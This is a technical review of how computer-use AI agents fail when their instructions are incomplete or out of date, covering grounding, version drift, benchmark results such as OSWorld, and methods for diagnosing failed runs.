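# How computer-use agents fail when their instructions are incomplete or out of date

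## How computer-use agents work and what they need to know

A computer-use agent is an AI model that does tasks on a computer by reading the screen and sending clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. It uses the same windows and menus as a person, so it can operate software that has no interface for programs, such as an old expenses portal or a desktop image editor. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial systems that can work this way, and OpenClaw is an open-source one.

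Much of this work depends on procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something in an application. This includes which control to use, where it is, what order to act in, and what should appear next. Agents often fail because they lack some of this knowledge. Their instructions may leave out where a control is or describe a version of the application that the user no longer runs. Even a very capable model can fail this way, just as an experienced office worker can struggle to find a setting after an update.

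### The agent's loop

A run begins with a task in ordinary language, for example "add a comment to the second paragraph asking for a source". A program around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model. Some agents receive an accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, or instead of it. The tree is a structured text list of the elements on the screen, with their roles, labels and positions. Operating systems and browsers maintain it mainly for screen readers. It gives exact names and coordinates, but it can omit things an application draws for itself, and an icon without a label may appear as a nameless button.

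The model then chooses an action, perhaps a left click at a point 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 96 from the top. The surrounding program performs the click, the application responds, and the program sends the model a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a step limit. Some set-ups let the model send several actions in one batch, which saves time but means it receives fewer screenshots.

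In symbols, the choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \pi(g, o_t, h_t, k)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $\pi$ is the model, including everything it learned in training, and $g$ is the task. The observation $o_t$ is the current screen, as a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The recent history $h_t$ holds earlier actions and often some earlier screens, usually shortened because a long run produces more than the model can take in at once. The last term, $k$, is guidance, which means any procedural knowledge that someone gives the agent from outside, such as a manual page, a tutorial or a recorded path through the application. It is often empty. A skill is a stored, reusable piece of guidance written for an agent, as text, code, images or a mixture.

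The application supplies the other half of the loop:

$$s_{t+1} = E_v(s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ covers everything true of the application at that moment, including the contents of closed menus and whether the document has unsaved changes. The next screen $o_{t+1}$ shows only part of the new state. The subscript $v$ is the version of the application. It appears in this equation but not in the first one, so the agent learns which version it faces only if the screen happens to show it or somebody states it in the task or the guidance.

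### Knowing the procedure, finding the control, checking the result

In a word processor that keeps its New Comment command on a Review tab, a complete instruction for adding a comment would be to select the sentence, open the Review tab, click New Comment and type the text. With or without this instruction, the agent has to know the procedure, meaning that comments attach to selected text and that the command is under Review.

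The agent also has to find the button on the current screen. This step, called grounding, means matching a described control to the element or point the agent should act on. Here the button might be a small speech-bubble icon in a row of similar icons, and a click a few pixels off opens something else.

Then the agent has to check the result. After a correct click, an empty comment box appears in the margin with the cursor inside it. If the click missed and the agent types anyway, the text goes into the document and replaces the selected sentence. The word processor treats this as ordinary typing. Such a mistake is a silent failure, meaning a wrong step that raises no error, so the agent carries on.

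Suppose the instruction omits the tab and reads only "select the sentence, click New Comment, type the text". The program opens on its Home tab, which has no New Comment button, so even an agent that is excellent at grounding can't locate the button on the screen. The agent might remember the Review tab from training, or open the tabs one by one until it finds the command. It might also click the closest match in view, such as a button for inserting a text box, and produce a document that looks roughly right.

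A different problem arises if a newer version moves the command to the Insert tab. The original instruction is then stale guidance, meaning that it was right for an earlier version but is at least partly wrong for the current one. The agent can still follow the first two steps, selecting the sentence and opening the Review tab. At the third step, it finds no New Comment button and has to decide whether it overlooked the button or the instruction is wrong. It may spend several steps searching the Review tab because the instruction names that tab, whereas an agent with the shortened instruction would have no reason to prefer it.

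Grounding has improved a great deal. The ScreenSpot-Pro test gives a model a screenshot of professional software and a description of a control, and the model has to locate the control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports a score of 92.7% for that model, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test supplies both the description and a screen that contains the control, a high score doesn't show whether the model would have known which control to look for or which tab to open first.

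### Where the knowledge can come from

Some of an agent's knowledge of an application comes from its model's training. A model trained on thousands of web pages about a popular word processor may need no instructions to add a comment. But training stops at some date, and the application keeps changing. If the model learned about the Review tab from an old version, it makes the same mistake as an agent with an outdated manual, and the user can't fix the problem by editing a manual. Training may also help little with small or in-house applications, because the public web may contain almost nothing about them.

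Guidance can fill these gaps because people can write it after training ends and for the specific application the agent is using. Its quality depends on who wrote it and how recently they checked it.

The agent can also explore the application by opening menus and reading what they contain. What it finds is current because it is looking at the installed version. But exploring takes extra steps, and some controls are unsafe to try because clicking Send or Delete can do irreversible damage. People learn software through a similar mixture of instruction and exploration. The annotators who wrote most of the tasks for XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, first watched YouTube tutorials, read official documentation and experimented with the programs themselves.

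### Version drift

Version drift is the difference between the application version that an agent's guidance or training covered and the version the agent is now using. *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two types.

In appearance drift, a control looks different or has moved but does the same thing. One example is the change of the Twitter icon to the X icon. An agent that searches for a blue bird will not find one, but the procedure for opening the app is still to tap its icon. Appearance drift is mainly a problem for grounding.

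In workflow drift, the steps needed to reach a goal have changed. Sun and colleagues give the example of changing an app's currency to US dollars, which may require a different series of screens in a later version. Reading the screen more accurately does not help much with that, because the agent needs a new sequence of steps.

Moving a control can cause either appearance drift or workflow drift. If New Comment moves from the left end of the Review tab to the right end, the written steps still hold, so this is appearance drift. If it moves to the Insert tab, one of the steps is now wrong, so this is workflow drift. Workflow drift can also add a step while leaving every old one valid. Suppose the newer word processor keeps a comment as a private draft until the user clicks Post. An agent following the old instruction would find each control where it expected, type the text, see it in the margin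 and stop without posting it, so no colleague would see the comment.

### How capable the agents are

The best-known test is OSWorld. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as 361 tasks in which a model gets an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A program then scores the result. People need about two minutes for the median task, and few tasks involve more than one or two applications.

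Scores on OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of the test, passed 83% in the first half of 2026 and have kept rising. In June, R&D World (2026) listed 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. By 7 August the leader had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the maintainers' results. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on that leaderboard, in a single run without an accessibility tree or writing code to act on the computer. The human baseline on the original OSWorld was 72.36%.

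XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because it thought such scores overstated what agents could do in real work. The new test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF tutorial through an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a message that arrives midway. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the older test.

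Task length alone greatly affects how often an agent succeeds. If each action independently had a 0.99 probability of success and the agent never repaired a mistake, it would finish 74% of 30-action tasks and 4% of 318-action tasks. Real agents with the same success rate per action would do better, because they repair some mistakes and many of their actions do no harm when they fail. Still, the calculation helps explain why checking matters much more in long tasks, and XLANG Lab lists skipped verification among the main causes of failure.

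OSWorld 2.0 has two scores, and they are easy to confuse. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, most of them automatic checks of the final files and application states. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy, or full completion, as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent satisfies per task. With $N$ tasks, checkpoint weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1 within each task, and $c_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

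$$\text{full} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j c_{ij} \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero. Researchers studying missing instructions should look at both scores, because an agent that never finds one necessary control may miss only one checkpoint but still fail the whole task.

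The best result at the June release was Claude Opus 4.8's, with a full-completion score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Two months later, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are partial scores, according to the notes on Steel's public leaderboard, but the article wrongly took the first to mean that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. Sai's full-completion score is 28.25%. OpenAI published no full-completion score for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Snorkel AI, a company that helped create the benchmark, ran the model itself and got 27.34%, which reduces Sai's lead from about ten points to less than one.

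These are the main results that Steel had collected by late November 2026:

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% | About $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | Not given | Only tasks that work offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | Maximum effort, 500 steps |
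| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Maximum effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% | Maximum effort, 500 steps |

The ranking depends on the score used, with Sai ahead of Claude Opus 5 on partial score but behind it on full completion. Small gaps probably mean little, because the rows mix different benchmark releases, graders and task sets. The official leaderboard does not solve this problem, since Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the maintainers had not updated the official one since 25 June. Excluding Anthropic's run on modified tasks, the best full-completion score is Muse Spark's 32.0%, so even the strongest agents in the table leave something wrong or unfinished in about two tasks out of three.

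Steel had no OSWorld 2.0 result for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a different test of long professional workflows, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had earlier reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. The gap suggests a change in the test's version or scoring more than a decline in the models.

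None of these OSWorld scores measures version drift. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services for OSWorld 2.0, partly so that site layouts would not change between runs. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it also means that every agent uses the same interface the annotators had when they wrote the task.

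## Finding out why a run failed

When a computer-use agent opens menu after menu and gives up without finding a setting, it may not know where the setting is, its clicks may never have reached the application, or the setting may not exist on that machine. Better instructions help only with the first problem.

Five questions, asked in order, distinguish most of the possible causes of a failed run. The order and the suggested reruns are inferred from the studies discussed below, none of which tested the whole procedure. "Route" means the sequence of menus, tabs and controls that leads to the goal.

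| Question | Evidence in the record | Single change that would confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the verdict right? | Final files and screens, compared with the wording of the task | A person does the task by hand on the same machine |
| Did the tool carry out the action? | The action the model requested, the tool's reply, and the screens before and after | A person performs that one action, then the agent continues |
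| Did the agent know the route? | The menus it opened, and whether the control ever appeared on its screen | Supply the route in words |
| Did it pick the right element? | Where the click landed, compared with the control the model named | Mark the target on the screenshot |
| Did it notice the result? | What the model wrote and did after the screen changed or stayed the same | State what should appear after the step |

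The order matters because a fault near the top of the table can look like one further down. For example, if a tool drops a click, the agent may look for another button and appear not to know that the first one was correct.

### Finding the first wrong step

The questions after the first apply only to the earliest step that went wrong. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose 204 failed runs on OSWorld. The annotators worked backwards from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that only inherited an old one. Two annotators working separately chose the same step in 85.8% of the runs. On the 144 runs by a Claude agent, the best model-based debugger matched both the humans' step and their detailed label only 19.4% of the time.

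Dividing a long run into subgoals makes it easier to find where the agent failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent has to finish the earlier ones before it can do the later ones. For each step, a judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. People labelled a set of example runs this way. GPT-5.6 Sol matched their labels on whether a subgoal was completed for 94.1% of subgoals, and it then judged the models under test.

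Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of these tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks differ as well as the scoring, with an average of 3.45 applications per task here and 1.34 in OSWorld, so the drop doesn't show that OSWorld's scoring is too lenient. The subgoal labels are more useful for diagnosis than the overall score because they distinguish an agent that failed at the first subgoal from one that failed at the ninth, while a check of the final file would give both zero.

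Finding out why a run failed requires a good record. It should include the screenshots before and after every action, the exact action, the model's stated reason, the tool's reply and the application's version. Screenshots matter most for the first question. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed the screenshots from the records they were auditing, and two AI judges changed their verdicts on 12 and 13 of 150 runs. The number of scoring errors caught fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

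### Was the verdict right?

That audit covered 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Dong and colleagues first decided whether the agent had really failed, and looked for a cause only if it had. They found that 23 of the runs (15.3%) had the wrong verdict. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken. Five more runs were too unclear to judge.

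The 15.3% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 runs that both AI judges and both groups of human reviewers labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one AI judge to 20.2% for one human group. The rate also varied by benchmark, from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to 10 of 57 on OSWorld and 5 of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench.

A run that fails because the task is broken can look like one that fails because the agent doesn't know the application. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. An agent could search the settings and system files for a long time, and its log would resemble that of an agent that didn't know where to look, even though no manual would have helped.

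Checker errors mislead in a different way, because the agent has often done something reasonable that the test's designers did not expect. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives examples from OSWorld-Verified. One agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checker accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and two other names. Another put a new column in position D, but the checker looked only at C. Someone who sees an unusual method marked "fail" may conclude that the agent didn't know the usual one. The paper's audit found no wrong passes among the runs that the scripts had passed, so on this test the failures are the results that need a second look.

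Automatic verifiers face the same problem. *VeriCUA* (2026), which describes an AI verifier for finished runs, reports 28 cases on OSWorld where the verifier seemed to have passed a failed run, but in about 18 of them the official checker was wrong. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labeled 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model, as having a plausible mismatch between the real and the recorded state, and people verified the labels. The label is a reason to check a run, but the percentages are not an estimate of how many verdicts are wrong, because a labeled run can also contain genuine mistakes by the agent.

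The simplest check is to have a person do the task in the same environment. If the person can't do it, the task is broken. If they can, their steps provide a reference route for the later questions.

### Did the tool carry out the action?

The software that takes the screenshots and performs the model's clicks also has faults. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this software in 40 open-source agents in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. They confirmed 335 failures, of which 119 were silent, meaning they produced wrong behaviour without stopping the run. Nine in ten of the agents had more than one type of defect.

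These numbers measure how widespread the defects are, but not how often they cause a run to fail. Shao and colleagues began with 99 confirmed defects from bug reports and then looked for the same defects in the other agents. Their definition is also broad enough to include cases where the model made an error, such as tapping item 70 on a screen with 66 items, and the tool failed to catch it.

Several of their cases would be easy to mistake for ignorance of the application:

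- UI-TARS-desktop typed a WhatsApp message and clicked the send button, but its own transparent status window lay over the button and received the click. The message was never sent.
- computer_use_ootb opened a dropdown list, and taking the next screenshot closed it. The agent kept reopening the list and never chose an option.
- autoMate replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with one of 500, which carried the page past the target.
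- SeeAct needed a table column that was out of view to the right. Its observation did not include the part of the table it could reach by scrolling sideways, so it repeatedly concluded that nothing matched and stopped.

In the first two cases the agent had the right procedure and the right control. A reader who saw only the list of actions might think it lacked the procedure for sending a message or using a dropdown. The screenshots before and after each action are better evidence, because they show that the requested action was sensible and the screen did not respond as it should have. The tool's reply is weaker evidence. In an agent called cua, the tool reported a key press as successful before the screen had finished updating, so the next screenshot still showed the old state.

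To confirm a tool fault, a person can restore the state just before the bad step and perform the same action with a real mouse or keyboard. If the application responds properly, the tool is the likely cause. This test is best done before giving the agent a route. Telling SeeAct to scroll the table right might have rescued its run, and the success would have looked like proof that the agent lacked knowledge of the site.

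### Did the agent know the route?

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this question, from a diary study. Eight blind people used OLLA, an agent they could operate through a screen reader, on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at 13.2%. In the partly completed runs, it completed an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps.

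GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and current models are much stronger, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the success rate. The rate also covers only the tasks people chose to try, and some participants stopped trying types of task that had failed before.

Before each action, the model received a screenshot and an accessibility tree. OLLA stored these with the model's stated reason and the action, so four annotators could see where each run failed. In 21.4% of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful runs, the agent failed to find a control that was behind another menu or dialog. The agent could set Word's margins to Narrow, an option that appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but it failed to set custom margins, which need a further dialog. In one run it reported that Word had no such option. When a user asked for a table of 15 by 15 cells, agents stopped at the edge of the visible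 grid and did not open the dialog for larger tables.

In 17.1% of the unsuccessful runs, GPT-5 relied on a procedure it had learned instead of the screen in front of it. (A run could have more than one label.) In one such run, the task was to insert a comment in Word. The model went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's documentation describes, even though the screen it had received as input showed the comment command under Home. Kodandaram and colleagues conclude that the learned procedure overrode what the interface showed.

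The agent had learned a documented way to insert a comment but did not check whether it suited the current screen. The effect is much like that of out-of-date guidance, except that the instruction came from the model's training. A general rule to prefer the Home tab would not solve the problem. When a user asked to protect a document with a password, the model placed the command under Home, but the correct route was through Review.

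The four other models tested on the same commands made this kind of mistake less often, in about 8% of their failed runs. So the tendency to trust a remembered procedure differs between models.

The record can help show whether the agent didn't know the route to an option or remembered a wrong one. An agent that doesn't know the route tends to open several menus or say that the option doesn't exist. An agent that remembers a wrong route is more likely to go straight to the wrong tab, and the reason it gives may mention a control that the current accessibility tree lists elsewhere. Supplying the correct route should help in both cases, so a second rerun could help distinguish them by leaving out the route and only asking the agent to read the current tab before opening another. If the agent then succeeds, the information it needed was already on the screen.

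A long search does not prove that what the agent was looking for exists. Wang and colleagues included some impossible subgoals in their tests, such as choosing a menu option that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on an impossible subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. GPT-5.6 Sol also had trouble judging whether a subgoal was possible. It scored 61.9 on a 100-point accuracy measure, and people scored 91.6. An option in an unopened submenu looks the same as one that does not exist. This is another reason for a person to do the task by hand first.

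### When the missing knowledge is about the work

Knowing where the controls are is not always enough. The developers of *OSWORLD 2.0* inspected failed runs and described five recurring kinds of failure:

- Agents missed information in the task, in the environment or from the user.
- They acted too slowly for a screen that was changing.
- They lacked knowledge of the domain or its working methods.
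- They did not verify their work or correct problems they had noticed.
- They forgot facts from early in a long run.

In the domain-knowledge failures, agents didn't understand what a valid result consists of. One task was to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a computer-aided design program. Agents read the dimensions and produced a plausible-looking bracket. But they didn't keep track of which dimension belonged to which feature, which basic shapes should make up each feature, or how to check the result, and the final geometry was wrong.

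A video-editing task failed in a similar way. Agents inferred the edit from still frames and made it with simple commands in ffmpeg, a command-line video tool. This lost the timeline structure and transition timing that the task required. GPT-5.5 tried to produce a video that looked similar instead of building a proper timeline. Claude Opus 4.7 did more of the work in the application, but its repeated repairs produced only part of the required structure.

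A list of menu locations would probably not have fixed either task, because the agents also needed a method, such as building the bracket feature by feature and measuring each feature against the drawing. If a rerun with the correct menu path still fails, the reader should check whether the guidance also explains how to do the work and what a correct result looks like.

It also matters whether the agent reached the point where it needed the knowledge. The same researchers labelled difficulties as "handled", "blocked" or "untested", with "untested" meaning that the agent had failed earlier for another reason or had taken a shortcut around the difficulty. If an agent loses the receipt before it opens the expenses portal, its failure doesn't show whether it could have used the portal.

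### Did it pick the right element?

Asking whether the agent failed at grounding or didn't know the route makes sense only if the correct control was on the screen when it acted. The evidence is the model's stated reason, compared with where it clicked. If the model wrote that it would press New Comment but clicked the icon beside it, the problem is grounding. If it wrote that it would press Insert Text Box and did so, the problem is that it didn't know the route.

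The likelihood of a grounding error depends on the model and the type of action. In *OSWorld-Pro*, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks made progress towards a feasible subgoal, compared with 39.0% of MiniMax M3's. MiniMax M3 sometimes missed the close button when it tried to close a window. Dragging was harder even for strong models, with 74.3% of Opus 4.8's drags and 41.0% of Opus 4.7's making progress. These figures don't measure grounding alone, because an accurate click on the wrong control also makes no progress.

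A timing problem can also look like a grounding error. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* has a pop-up that keeps moving. Agents saw its close button and chose the right coordinates, but the button had moved by the time the click arrived.

To confirm a grounding error, someone can rerun the step with the route written out, then rerun it with a box drawn around the target on the screenshot. The written route should come first because the box also shows the agent which control to use. If the agent fails with the written route and succeeds with the box, it probably had the information it needed but could not find the target on the screen.

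We can't tell from published failure statistics how common each cause is, because researchers define the categories differently. Dong and colleagues attributed 13.9% of the 122 genuine failures in their audit to execution and grounding, and 35.2% to planning. Zhang and colleagues in the CUADebug study assigned 110 of their 204 failures to reasoning and control. Neither scheme has a category for not knowing the application. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, has AI judges classify a missed step as a planning failure and a control that the agent couldn't find as a grounding failure, although missing knowledge could explain both. Kodandaram and colleagues counted the misplaced password command as a grounding error, but the procedure here would call it a wrong route. *Agent S2* (2025) comes closer to identifying missing knowledge, with separate categories for not knowing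 how to operate an element and for struggling to find one.

### Did it notice the result?

An agent can take the right action, or a harmless wrong one, and then misread what happened. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures in the mis-scoring audit, the largest group, agents repeated an action that had no effect. One clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

An agent can repeat an action for more than one reason. Dong and colleagues classed repetition as a feedback failure when the agent had a workable plan but did not notice that the action had done nothing, and as a planning failure when it could not come up with an alternative. The second may happen when an agent knows only one route to a command. The agent's stated reasons can help tell the causes apart. Writing "The menu is now open" when the menu is closed suggests that the agent misread the screen. Writing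 "The menu did not open, trying again" suggests that it needs another route, or that the tool is at fault.

Other agents stop too early. In the diary study, one run reached Word's export dialog and selected PDF but never clicked the final Save button. Which error is more common seems to depend on how the agent reads the screen. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) classifies 3,037 failures on deliberately altered web tasks. Six agents read pages as text, and in 34% to 77% of each one's failures, the agent accepted a misleading sign of success. Two of the three agents that worked only through the visible interface mostly failed by repeating the same action.

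Instructions often leave out what should appear after a step. The rerun for this question adds one sentence saying what should appear, such as "a file named report.pdf should now be in the folder". If the agent then notices the missing file and goes back to click Save, the original instructions lacked either the expected result or a prompt to check for it.

### What a successful rerun proves

A single successful rerun is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without one. Zhang and colleagues restarted 144 failed runs from one step before the first error. The agent completed 13.9% of them without a diagnosis and 31.9% with a human diagnosis and a suggested correction.

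If a task had that 13.9% chance of success on every unaided attempt, three or more successes in five attempts would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. The chance of success varies a great deal between real tasks, so it is better to run the same task several times with the change and several times without it.

Diagnoses should be compared by whether the agent gets past the step that failed. With the human diagnosis, the agent fixed the original error in 75 of the 144 runs but completed only 46, because fixing one mistake often left others. In a user study of a tool that lets people edit an agent's plan, *Plover* (2026) likewise found that isolated errors could be repaired, but errors that had spread through later steps were much harder to fix.

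A successful rerun may not show that the diagnosis was right. In the same experiment, automatic diagnoses raised completion to 28.5%, nearly as much as human diagnoses did, although they seldom exactly matched the step and label humans had chosen. Some of the benefit may have come from a general warning to be careful, or from advice that was useful despite the wrong label. A fairer comparison would give the agent a hint of similar length about another part of the application.

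The hint should also be short and apply only to the failing step. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested this with eight older agents on recorded phone and web tasks. 20% of the kinds of screen accounted for 60.4% of the failures. Guidance on only those screens raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points, while guidance on every screen lowered it by 3.2. The gain was 1.9 points on runs that had not been used to identify those screens. If someone pastes a whole manual into the rerun and the agent still fails, the manual may have contained the missing line, and the rest of the text may have caused the failure.

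## Measuring the effect of missing steps and unclear locations

Rerunning a task with one added sentence can show what an agent lacked on that task. To measure how much missing knowledge hurts performance across many tasks, a test must change only the knowledge or the instruction. Researchers have done this by asking models questions about applications, by rewording the description of a control on a fixed screenshot, and by running whole tasks with more or less complete instructions and skills. Asking questions takes the fewest resources, while running whole tasks is closest to real use.

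### Asking about the application without acting in it

When a model only has to answer a question, it has no click to miss and no long run to lose track of. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, collected 3,483 questions about 292 desktop, phone and web applications. (GUI stands for graphical user interface, meaning the windows, menus and buttons on a screen.) The questions cover three kinds of knowledge:

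- Interface knowledge is knowing what a control does, what state it is in and what the layout means, such as which of two cities on a flight page is the departure city.
- Interaction knowledge is knowing what an action will do, or which action turned one screen into another.
- Procedure knowledge is knowing the order of the steps and whether the task is finished.

Annotators wrote the first interface questions from screenshots, and GPT-5 generated more. The researchers used a small model to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone, and people checked the rest. A box or dot on the screenshot marks the control in question, so the model doesn't have to find it. The interaction questions use screenshots from before and after an action, and their wrong options are close to the right answer, such as a drag in the opposite direction. For step order, GPT-5 wrote a plan, annotators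 verified it, and the researchers shuffled the steps.

The completion questions show the last few screenshots of a run. In one question, the task was to remove the Freeform app from a Mac's Dock, but the user had removed a different app. Three models, including o3, answered that the task was complete.

The models in that paper date from 2025. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) gives results on the same questions for GUI-Owl-1.5, a newer family of models trained to operate screens. The 32-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 model scored higher overall than any model in the original paper.

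| Share of questions answered correctly | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: state | 83.0% | 74.8% | 49.5% | 77.1% |
| Interface: function of a control | 84.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Interface: layout | 88.4% | 82.6% | 59.4% | 85.8% |
| Interaction: effect of an action | 74.8% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 70.7% |
| Interaction: type of action | 76.0% | 70.2% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
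| Interaction: exact details of the action | 45.8% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 64.1% |
| Procedure: is the task finished? | 69.5% | 70.3% | 38.7% | 73.4% |
| Procedure: order of steps | 95.5% | 91.6% | 55.3% | 88.7% |
| Overall | 73.3% | 66.5% | 44.3% | 75.5% |

The strongest models do well on questions about the order of steps, but those questions supply the steps. When Shi and colleagues removed the answer options from the interface questions, GPT-5-Chat's score fell from 85% to between 52% and 55%, depending on which model judged the answers. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of recalling and expressing the answer, and think the underlying knowledge is the same. Even if they are right, the lower score is probably the better guide for agents, because an agent that needs a command on an unopened tab has to remember the tab without a list to choose from.

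A model can also score low for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training in operating screens, scores 22.2% on questions about the effects of actions, compared with 51.7% for the original. Shi and colleagues suggest that the training made the model worse at following the question format.

Newer training seems to have closed some of the gap. The 8-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5, which was trained on questions about applications and descriptions of how screens change, scored 61.6% on the exact details of actions. That is ten points more than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size and family. Every model still had trouble predicting what unusual actions would do in *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a test with 2,753 items on six operating systems.

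The scores themselves are better supported than the claim that missing knowledge limits success on real tasks. The evidence for that claim includes some persuasive cases from OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed all 32 attempts to add a speaker note to a slide. It kept inserting comments or text boxes because it lacked the information that the View menu opens the notes pane. In another task, it had to turn comma-separated text into a table but left the separator set to tabs. It completed such tasks once the researchers gave it the missing information.

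The gain was smaller across OSWorld as a whole, where the same model completed 24.8% of tasks without a plan, 28.2% with a plan written by people and 30.8% with a plan written by o3.

Shi and colleagues also turned 39 of their questions into tasks. One question was whether a search page was limiting its results to Japan, and the matching task was to turn that limit on. No model completed a task when it had answered the matching question wrongly, and the paper concludes that the knowledge is necessary for success. But even after a right answer, the models succeeded only 0% to 20% of the time. Two of the five models never succeeded, so their results can't show whether knowledge made a difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 8.3% of the time when it had answered correctly. At that rate, an agent would fail ten tasks in a row 42% of the time by chance alone.

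Asking a model questions is most useful for choosing between models, or for checking whether a model knows a particular application before writing guidance for it. The questions should be open and about the route, such as "Which tab has New Comment in this version?" A model that answers incorrectly can't recall the route, but it might still find the command by looking.

### Changing the description and keeping the screen

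*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests how the wording of an instruction affects where an agent clicks by describing the same target in two ways on the same screenshot. It uses 390 steps from recorded web tasks. One version of each instruction names the target, such as the "Submit" button, and the other gives its position relative to a landmark, such as the button above "Email". The model makes one click, which counts as correct if it lands inside the target.

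They also changed the saved pages in three ways that kept the target: zooming out to 70%, applying a new visual style with the buttons in a different order, and shrinking the text.

All three models tested have 7 billion parameters and the same base, Qwen2.5-VL. UI-TARS-1.5 has extra training on screens, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks. On the unchanged pages, the three models hit 87% to 93% of the targets named in the instructions. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each change, with a minus sign where it rose.

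| Change | GTA1 | Qwen2.5-VL | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position instead of name, page unchanged | 27.1 | 41.9 | 56.0 |
| 70% zoom, target named | 3.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 70% zoom, target given by position | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| New style and button order, target named | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| New style and button order, target given by position | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Smaller text, target named | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
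| Smaller text, target given by position | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

In one item, the target is an "Interactions" link to the left of "Side effects". To write the relational instruction, a program found that "Side effects" was the clickable element nearest the target and worked out the direction, producing "Click on the link to the left of 'Side effects'". The model interpreted this correctly, writing that it needed the "Interactions" link on the left, but then clicked a link on the right.

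Restyling changed the outcome of 14.9% of clicks, nearly as many as the zoom did (15.5%). Its average effect was small because 378 clicks went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so the changes almost cancelled out. With the zoom, 485 went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. If an agent repeats the same few clicks every day, a redesign could break one of them even if average accuracy stays the same.

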